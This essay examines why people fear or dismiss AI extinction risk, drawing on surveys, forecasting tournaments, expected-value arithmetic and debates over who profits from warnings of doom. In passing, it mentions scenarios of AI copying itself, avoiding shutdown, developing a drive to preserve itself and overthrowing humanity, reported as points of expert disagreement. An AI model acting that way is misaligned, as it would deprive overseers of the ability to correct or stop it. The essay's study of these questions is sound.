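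The more indiscriminate the fear of AI is, the more this argument debunks it. An onlooker learns nothing from seeing the first animal run, because it runs from everything. Seeing the third animal run raises the chance of a predator from 0.5% to about 4%, since 4 of its 104 escapes are from predators. To debunk the fear, Shermer would have to show that people who fear AI are more like the first animal than the third. His examples show that people in general raise many false alarms, but he doesn't measure whether the people who see more patterns in noise are also the ones who fear AI.

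By the same arithmetic, a government that thinks an AI catastrophe improbable may still be right to take precautions, provided the burden is small compared with the loss they might prevent. If fleeing used up 10 units instead of 1, an animal that always fled would lose 10,000, twice as much as one that never fled, and the selective animal would do best, losing 2,040 in total. Inspecting AI systems before release is a fairly small burden, but halting AI development for decades might mean giving up new medicines and much else, so justifying it would require a higher probability of catastrophe.

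The arithmetic also supports acting as if a danger were real, not believing that it probably is. An animal that flees at every rustle has no reason to think any particular one comes from a predator. A person who goes from "this is worth guarding against" to "this will probably kill us" needs evidence for the second claim.

Evolution shaped these reactions for split-second decisions. Nesse points out that with more information, an animal can have fewer false alarms without being any less safe. The debate about AI has lasted for years, which gives people time to check their first reaction. Patternicity therefore explains initial fear at a headline better than it explains an opinion formed after long study, although study may not remove the first reaction.

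### People who already expect the end

If all humans inherited a readiness for alarm, that readiness cannot explain why only some of them fear AI. One difference between people is whether they already expect the world to end. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues measured this expectation for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026). They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 Americans in mid-2025, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

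Nearly one in three agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the physical destruction of the Earth.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these included spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*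 describe how the answers related to each of the five dimensions of belief in the questionnaire.

| Dimension of belief | People who scored higher tended to |
|---|---|
| Closeness: the end will come soon | see the risk as more severe and support extreme action |
| Human cause: people will bring it about | see the risk as more severe and support extreme action |
| Divine cause: God or another supernatural force will bring it about | give less support to extreme action |
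| Personal control: one's own actions affect the outcome | accept drastic intervention by government |
| Emotional tone: the end will ultimately be good | tolerate more risk, but also support extreme action |

The last result puzzled the researchers, since someone who welcomes the end has little reason to prevent it. The result held when they controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. The general pattern also held when they controlled for neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious and low) and political conservatism.

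Belief in a human-caused ending and belief in a God-caused one thus go with opposite responses to danger. Someone who thinks people are about to destroy the world has a reason to stop them, while someone who thinks God has fixed the date may see no point in trying. An AI catastrophe would be a human-caused ending, so a general inclination to believe in the apocalypse would not push everyone towards the same view of AI policy. It might even push the same person in opposite directions. Among the Christian groups, evangelicals scored highest both on believing the end is near, which goes with more support for action, and on believing God will cause it, which goes with less.

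Research on climate change also suggests caution about the divine-cause result. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence linking end-times beliefs to climate attitudes as mixed. It cites a study of young evangelical students for whom the apocalypse could mean the renewal of the Earth as well as its destruction.

The study grouped AI with disinformation under technological risk. If the 1,409 participants were split evenly among the five kinds of risk, only about 280 would have judged technological risk. Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime see risks "like climate change, pandemics or AI" as more severe. But a participant who rated technological risk as severe might have been thinking of disinformation rather than extinction.

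Across all five risks, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the danger was, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds. These figures are respectable for survey research on attitudes and correspond to a correlation of about 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But knowing all of a stranger's end-of-world beliefs would reduce your typical error in guessing how severe they think a danger is by only about 8%.

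The direction of cause is also uncertain. Someone who has concluded that AI may kill everyone within twenty years will agree that the world could end in their lifetime and that humans will be responsible. In that case, fear of AI produced the belief about the end of the world. Questioning people only once cannot show which came first, and Billet's team did not claim that it could.

### Religious faith

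Religious people tend to be somewhat more negative about AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, the more religious respondents were more anxious about AI. In a sample of 411 religious Americans, those with stronger faith were more likely to see AI as a threat. The paper also examines three possible reasons for the link in the American sample: moral conservatism or progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his own image, and discomfort with people "playing God". The results suggest that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature help explain it.

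None of this requires expecting doom. Someone who objects to AI because making an artificial mind seems to intrude on God's work would object just as much if the machine were harmless.

*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) asked about something closer to doomism. It surveyed 159 Americans about the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. More religious participants expected worse consequences, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. However, the listed consequences included loneliness, while the questions about fear asked more directly about AI becoming uncontrollable. Fear's correlation with religiosity was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Age, education and political orientation were not significantly related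 to fear either, but women were more afraid than men.

### Anxious and lonely people

Critics who call doomers neurotic have some evidence, though it is old for this subject. In June 2023, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Participants who scored higher on neuroticism or loneliness viewed AI's large-scale effects less favourably, while those who were more agreeable, had better social lives or were more comfortable with technology viewed them more favourably.

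Most participants disagreed with p(doom) statements, such as the claim that AI will take over the world. Two months earlier, 46% of Americans had told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but people can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen. Few participants seem to have had a high p(doom), and a link between neuroticism and a gloomy view of AI does not establish a link between neuroticism and a high p(doom).

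In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking ran a broader study of who worries about AI. As Travis M. explains in *Study Report*, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from low-quality content and scams to autonomous weapons and superintelligence. People who worried about one problem usually worried about the others. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings. This supports the suspicion that some people who tell pollsters they fear extinction dislike AI in general and would say yes to a question about almost any harm.

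Travis M. then tried to predict each person's average concern from 12 characteristics, including age, education, income, politics, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI. Together they explained 8% of the variation. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a noticeable difference, and both effects were small. Religiosity, measured separately from spirituality, made no noticeable difference, and neither did self-rated knowledge. Just ten participants called themselves experts, so the study cannot show whether real expertise makes people more or less worried.

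Temperament could explain more than the 8%, because the 12 characteristics did not include neuroticism, loneliness or belief in the end of the world. The average also gave superintelligence no more weight than plagiarism. But the result makes it hard to attribute worry about AI to one kind of person. Politics predicted nothing overall, which fits the polls showing that the gap between liberals and conservatives opened mainly in 2026.

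Temperament is a clear example of a truth-insensitive cause of belief. An anxious person would probably worry about AI whether or not it was dangerous. Temperament also undermines confidence based only on feeling calm, since a placid person would probably feel calm either way.

### Biases that make people too calm

In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (2026), Joe Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, imagines a new kind of nuclear power that would provide cheap energy for the whole world but would have a 10% chance of killing everyone within the next 50 years. He thinks most people would decide to wait. Yet an Anthropic researcher gave a similar figure for AI over a much shorter period, and development continued at full speed.

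Wiggins attributes the difference to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the emotion it arouses. AI arouses little dread in someone who mostly uses it to write emails. But many people may be calm because they don't believe Evan Hubinger's figure, a possibility Wiggins's comparison leaves out. Hubinger's figure is one expert's estimate, whereas the 10% in the nuclear example is a given fact.

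Psychologists have described several other biases that could make people underestimate the danger:

- **Reliance on past examples.** The availability heuristic, which Kuran and Sunstein use to explain how alarm spreads, can also work the other way. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* cites the argument that people neglect new dangers and very rare catastrophes because they have no examples to recall.

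- **Poor intuition for exponential growth.** If a system's ability doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Someone who expects each six months to add only as much as the first would predict an elevenfold increase. Trippenbach and colleagues note that even highly educated people make this mistake. It leads to undue calm only if the growth really continues.
- **Avoidance of thoughts of death.** Reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world, so they may dismiss a message that everyone will die. In five studies that PsyPost describes, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul could accept end-of-the-world scenarios more readily than others, which suggests that the belief protects them from the fear.
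- **Normalcy bias.** People tend to assume that life will go on as usual, even after a credible warning.
- **Scope neglect.** Feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The death of eight billion people does not feel a thousand times worse than the death of eight million.

Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction messages with others. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18 and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

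The test supports the claim that extinction is a poor campaign theme, but it doesn't show which bias is responsible. Participants may have avoided the thought of death or found the messages implausible. The method also makes participants choose between messages, so a message can come last and still worry people. And the test took place almost a year before the September 2026 warnings.

Nobody has measured these biases and the ones that produce alarm on a single scale, so we cannot say that they cancel exactly. A critic who cites patternicity and a campaigner who cites normalcy bias can each explain away the other's opinion without examining any premise of the risk argument.

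### Stable traits and a changing level of fear

In YouGov polls, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in April 2026. A rough calculation shows how much a personal trait would have had to change to cause this. If worry about AI follows a bell curve, and everyone above a fixed level of worry says they are concerned, average worry would have had to rise by about 0.23 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people differ.

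If end-of-world beliefs have a correlation of about 0.39 with worry, entirely because they cause it, they would have to strengthen by 0.6 standard deviations to explain the rise in worry. The average American would have to become as apocalyptic as someone previously at the 73rd percentile. For a trait with a correlation of 0.21, such as religiosity in Coelho and colleagues' survey, the average person would have to reach what was previously the 87th percentile. Either change would have had to happen in about 16 months.

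Apocalyptic belief was common in the United States long before most people worried about AI. In December 2012, nearly four in ten Americans saw recent natural disasters as evidence of the biblical end times, according to Christianity Today's *Amid the Mayan Calendar Hysteria, Some Interesting ‘End Times’ Research* (2012). In a Pew Research Center survey published in December 2022, 39% said they were living in the end times, according to ArcaMax's *How ‘apocalypse’ became a secular as well as religious idea*. These figures give no sign that belief rose over the decade, but the surveys asked different questions, so they cannot prove that it stayed the same.

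Broader beliefs about whether the world is safe or dangerous also change slowly. *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness* cites research in which such beliefs were fairly stable and only weakly connected to major life events. Six studies in *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* linked people's beliefs about the world to how threatening they found a pandemic, but experiments that tried to change those beliefs did not affect how threatening people found it.

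Traits could still affect who responds when something else changes. The same warning might frighten an anxious person but not a calm one, so average fear could rise without anyone's temperament changing. Testing this would require a survey that measured people's traits before the warnings of September 2026 and questioned the same people afterwards. It would show whom the warnings frightened, but not who had judged the danger correctly.

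## Moral certainty and agreement within groups

Many critics think AI doomers are too sure of themselves and agree with one another mainly because they move in the same circles. Bristow and colleagues report both criticisms from AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased automated decisions. These researchers accuse people who work on alignment of making absolute claims without admitting uncertainty, and describe them as a cloistered group of mostly affluent, secular, highly educated white men, with the blind spots that come with that background.

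### Confidence, conviction and stakes

The charge of certainty mixes up three things. Confidence means giving doom a high probability. Moral conviction is the belief that building advanced AI is wrong, not merely unwise. Urgency is the belief that people should act now, perhaps only because they could lose so much. A fatalist is confident but sees no point in acting. Someone might be certain that companies have no right to gamble with other people's lives and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

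Expected value shows why urgency doesn't require confidence. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. To use invented numbers, suppose a delay in AI development would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people from 10% to 9%. The delay would also hold back new medicines, and 20 million people would die as a result.

| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Expected lives saved by the delay | After subtracting the 20 million |
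|---|---|---|
| 95% | 760 million | +740 million |
| 10% | 80 million | +60 million |
| 1% | 8 million | −12 million |
| 0.1% | 0.8 million | −19.2 million |

The delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 2.5%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 95% should both support it, so supporting a delay doesn't show that a person is certain of doom.

People's confidence that AI will cause catastrophe affects how much they would sacrifice to prevent it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain. They put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30%, and favour gradual measures such as keeping AI companies honest. Alexander estimates that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, puts the chance at 95 to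 99%. MIRI wants an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable.

### Pascal's mugging

Expected value can also lead to absurd conclusions. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2007, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You are almost sure the stranger is lying, but they can threaten as many people as they like, and at some point the expected loss exceeds the few dollars. Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness makes it reasonable to believe in God. Some critics think AI doomism likewise uses a vast loss to make up for a negligible probability.

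This objection is strong against some arguments. If someone puts the chance of extinction at one in a trillion but counts 10³⁰ possible future people among the victims, the expected loss is 10¹⁸ lives, almost entirely because the assumed population is so large. With an estimate of 10%, the expected loss is large even if only people alive today are counted. A 10% chance is also closer to the risk in a round of Russian roulette (about 17%) than to the odds of winning a lottery. A critic who thinks 10% is far too high is disputing the evidence for the estimate.

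The objection applies better to one person's actions. A donor whose gift lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is relying on a tiny probability, even if the danger is large.

Alexander discusses the harder problem that AI is only one of many alleged catastrophes. Other people warn about falling sperm counts, dying insects or collapsing birth rates, and each group can say that nobody should be more than 90% sure it is wrong. If society had transformed itself after every such warning, it would have done so dozens of times for disasters that never came. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force. But ignoring speculative dangers left the United States unprepared for COVID-19. Alexander thinks that people need practical wisdom to tell the cases apart, and that AI deserves more concern than sperm counts.

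He also claims that it is hard to get below a 5 to 10% chance of the full nightmare within a decade. This seems too strong, because someone who gives each of the risk argument's five premises a 40% chance gets about 1%, even with no time limit.

### How certain the warnings are

The charge of certainty fits some warnings much better than others. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add that they are not exaggerating. But they call the situation "not hopeless", because people can still decide not to build it. They are nearly certain that building superintelligence this way would kill everyone, but much less certain that anyone will build it. For example, if the chance of doom is 95% once somebody builds it,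 and the chance that somebody does is 60%, then p(doom) is 57%.

Yudkowsky dislikes the term "p(doom)". In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wants people to discuss the underlying factual questions first and combine their answers into a guess only at the end. One participant replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged people to quote p(doom) by writing about improving humanity's odds in an earlier essay. Yudkowsky answered that he had never given an absolute number in that essay.

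Even the conditional claim is extremely confident. A December 2025 review in Lawfare points out that it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that an overconfident person can still be right. The blunt style is partly deliberate. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that it might put some people off, but somebody had to say what was happening.

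Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans, "greater than 10%", is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive the decade. He also considered current risks low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives other researchers' figures as 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher".

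The best-known joint warning about AI is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It says that the world should give priority to reducing the chance that AI wipes out humanity, as it should for other large dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics (reprinted in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence gives no probability, so a person who put the risk at 1% could have signed it without exaggerating. In a poll two months after its publication, 70% of American voters agreed with it.

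Even a modest estimate of AI risk, such as exactly 10%, can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks readers to imagine a die with a star on one side. Three other sides are hidden and may or may not have stars, and the last two have none. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and only looking at the hidden sides can narrow that range. CSET thinks uncertainty about AI is mostly of this kind, so a range may be more honest than a single number.

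### What conviction does to persuasion

Psychologists call an attitude a "moral conviction" when a person bases it on right and wrong rather than taste or custom. In studies that Linda Skitka and two colleagues published in 2005, people with stronger moral convictions on subjects such as abortion wanted more distance from those who disagreed. Groups divided over a moral issue were less cooperative and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling it. The desire for distance remained after the researchers accounted for how extreme, important and certain people's attitudes were, so strength of opinion alone did not explain it.

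Moral conviction can also help people dissent. In a later experiment by Skitka and others, people who opposed torture on moral grounds were less likely to give in to a majority that supported it. If the same is true of AI, a group convinced that building it is wrong may be harsh to members with doubts, but an employee with that conviction may be more willing to break with colleagues, as Jacob Coxon did.

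A very confident speaker can persuade an audience, at least briefly. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose a range for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

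The less people had heard about the subject beforehand, the more they changed their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard a little, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. After about an hour of discussion, their confidence in their answers had also risen by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept their estimate and two lowered it.

The newcomers may have responded to good arguments they hadn't met before, or to a persuasive speaker whose arguments had weaknesses only experts could see. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and ten experts are too few to show much. No one gave a more hedged version of the talk for comparison, so it's unclear whether Soares's certainty helped or hindered him. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who had chosen to attend may have felt pressure to agree with him, even though their answers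 were anonymous.

### How a hundred opinions can count as two

When many researchers agree that AI is dangerous, their number seems to be evidence. How much evidence depends on how they came to agree.

One way is selection. People who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, so safety researchers will report worry in a survey even if their research taught them nothing. People who think AI is safe may likewise prefer to build it. Alexander suspects his own age played a part, because he learned about AI in his twenties, an age when he thinks everyone needs a crusade to save the world.

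Members of a group also defer to those they consider better informed. This can be sensible for each of them, as in Kuran and Sunstein's informational cascades, but somebody who repeats a respected colleague's estimate adds no new evidence. Dissenters can also lose friends and standing, whatever happens to their salary or grants. If doubters keep quiet or leave, the group will seem more united than it was.

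Statisticians have a formula for the effect of such connections. Suppose *n* people each estimate the same quantity and their errors are equally large on average. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel, and the variance of the group's average (a measure of its typical squared error) is only 1/*n* of one person's. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the errors cancel less well, and the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of one person's. The group is then only as accurate as a smaller number of independent people, called the effective sample:

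effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about 2.

| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions to which 100 are equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Recruiting more people with the same connections hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million opinions are worth no more than two.

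The *r* in the formula is the correlation between people's errors, not between their opinions. A hundred accurate thermometers in one room will show nearly the same temperature because they all measure it correctly. AI researchers might agree for the same reason, or because they all learned the same mistake from the same few essays. Nobody can calculate *r* for p(doom) estimates, because nobody yet knows the errors. The formula therefore can't show that the researchers are wrong, but it does show that even a modest correlation between their errors would make a long list of signatures much weaker evidence than it looks.

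### Forecasters who failed to persuade each other

If the two sides disagreed only because they had heard different arguments, exchanging those arguments should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice.

A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in those threats, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried other people were, as one might expect if they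 mostly talked to people who agreed with them.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

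| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

At the end, the concerned group's forecast was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that powerful AI was coming, but the sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour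 would make them more concerned. One of the questions that mattered most to the disagreement was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

For both groups, another informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may reflect deference, which makes many opinions count as only a few independent ones. But a well-informed colleague would often change their mind because of new evidence, so a careful person should take notice. There is clearer evidence of a connected group in how the institute recruited the concerned participants. They came through referrals from the effective altruism movement and from staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for the study.

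Such stalemates also occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with opponents in this way said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### What the experts disagree about

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 people who work on AI to take part, and 111 replied. Most were academic researchers, and about 9% worked on AI safety. Their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and thought that "we can always just turn off our AIs". The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

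The people least worried about catastrophe tended to know least about the arguments for it. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the risk argument's second premise, that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep operating and gather resources. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

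Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The data also fit the opposite explanation, that people study AI safety because they already worry about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI risk. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The more worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance as well.

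Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. None had a clear effect on participants' opinions. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, a good explanation should have reduced it, though five minutes of reading does little to remedy unfamiliarity, and only 87 people continued past the reading.

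The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues shows how much of the disagreement is about values. It covers 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models extracted arguments from the episodes, and two human reviewers who checked 200 of these had no reservations about 196. The models then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found 7,526 pairs that contradicted each other. For each pair, the models identified the root disagreements, from which the others followed. The expected share in the table is how often each type of disagreement would occur if people disagreed about every kind of premise equally.

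| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Present facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

The two sides disagreed about values less often than expected, though such disagreements should be unusually common if moral conviction divided them. The method can detect these disputes, since guests who discussed AI companions on the same podcasts disagreed about values roughly three times as often. But someone might believe in doom because their friends do and still argue for it entirely in terms of cause and effect.

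### Confident sceptics and accelerationists

Sceptics can be just as certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's estimate as "a confident 0%", although Field cites a post in which LeCun put it below 1%. The difference matters because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, whereas a frightening test result can still raise an estimate of 0.5%.

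The sceptical forecasters' 0.12% means they are 99.88% sure that no catastrophe will happen by 2100, which is a higher level of certainty than MIRI's 95 to 99%. They can be this sure without being overconfident, because most specific predictions about the next century will be false. Many of them still considered 0.12% worryingly high.

Superforecasters may also share errors. People who all assume that the world changes slowly will tend to make the same mistakes when it changes quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had since been settled. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the specialists gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical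 Olympiad by July 2025, which it did.

But this doesn't show that the worried specialists are right about extinction, because a forecaster can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their view of the long-term risks.

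Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, also often express moral conviction. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen called it a form of murder to let people die because the AI that could have saved them was delayed. The expected-value table can support the accelerationists' conclusion too, because at a 1% chance of catastrophe, delay leads to more deaths than it prevents. An accelerationist who relies on that calculation needs good reasons for the 1%, and might argue that people can always turn a misbehaving system off. In Field's survey, participants who wanted human-level AI soon tended to agree with that claim, while those who never wanted it built tended to disagree.

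Alexander also offers a psychological explanation for scepticism. He writes that the danger would change everything if it were real, and that people conclude it isn't real because such a change would be inconvenient. He admits that he dismisses other alarming claims in the same way. Like loyalty to a worried group, this motive can produce a belief whether or not the belief is true.

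## Who gains from warnings of doom

In 2023, after AI executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, the law professor Ryan Calo asked in Undark why the people building AI were raising the alarm about it. He thought most of the signatories were sincere, but saw two ways their industry could gain. First, pointing to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice than repairing the harm AI already does. Second, doomsaying is "great marketing", because people who hear that a product could end humanity are likely to think it important.

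Other critics have named other beneficiaries. Their claims fall into four groups, which predict different behaviour.

| Claim | Who would gain | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Doom advertises the product | AI companies and their investors | Companies warn most when they need money, staff or customers |
| Doom brings rules that shut out rivals | The largest AI companies | They support strict laws, especially ones that small rivals can't afford to obey |
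| Donors created the concern | Organisations that depend on grants | Concern follows the money and fades when it stops |
| Alarm pays individuals | Researchers, campaigners and authors | People who warn end up richer or more admired than if they had kept quiet |

A single motive is unlikely to explain everyone who warns of doom. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes a debate among deeply divided factions, only some of which seek business revenue.

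### Doom as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but calls the product harmful instead of good. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* takes an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, and a critic who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray repeats that sales pitch as an accusation. Vice interviewed Vinsel for a podcast that applied the idea to AI, including the fear that AI will turn us all into paperclips.

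A critic can engage in criti-hype sincerely and earn nothing from it. But the charge of criti-hype assumes that the company's claims are inflated. Anyone who warned in 1945 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city agreed with the bomb's makers about its power, and was right. To establish that AI doomers are engaging in criti-hype, one first has to show that AI won't become as powerful as its makers expect.

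Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case in their book *The AI Con*. They told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, why they see boosters and doomers as flip sides of the same coin. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they write that anyone concerned for humanity's future should be trying to cut carbon emissions, but AI developers are in "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy. This conduct is reasonable evidence about developers who issue warnings while building bigger models. The argument doesn't apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants them to stop.

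Ball's explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions most people can't understand, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. In his view, they imply that AI is dangerous precisely because it is a product of their genius. His essay presents the extinction story as one the industry imposed on everyone else. Yet he also notes that Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and that Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had no AI product to sell in the 1960s.

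The idea seems to have reached the companies from outside. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, boasted in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Freethink quotes his examples, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, an early contributor to the forum who credited Yudkowsky for his interest in the field. Habryka had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the dates support his claim. Even if the idea came from outside, the companies could still exploit it.

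It is less obvious how the AI industry would profit from these warnings. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calls warnings of apocalypse a proven way to build market hype, but heard from many readers who couldn't see the benefit of saying that your industry is working towards human extinction. The writer Brian Phillips (2026) replies that AI companies are asking for a trillion dollars on the promise of controlling the future, unlike Ford, whose chief executive doesn't boast about how lethal a new pickup truck will be. Phillips adds that investors can ignore the worst outcome, since their losses won't matter if the world ends.

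Some invented numbers show when this would work. Suppose a company will be worth $3 trillion if its AI transforms the economy and $0.2 trillion if it doesn't. An investor who puts the chance of transformation at 20% values the company at $0.76 trillion. If a frightening warning persuades the investor that the chance is 40%, the valuation rises to $1.32 trillion. But the warning might also lead governments to ban the company's strongest systems, which would leave the company worth $0.2 trillion. The warning raises the valuation only if the investor thinks such a ban is less than 50% likely.

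Anthropic is the best real example. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The blog post with the warning also said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures could attract investors as well as alarm readers.

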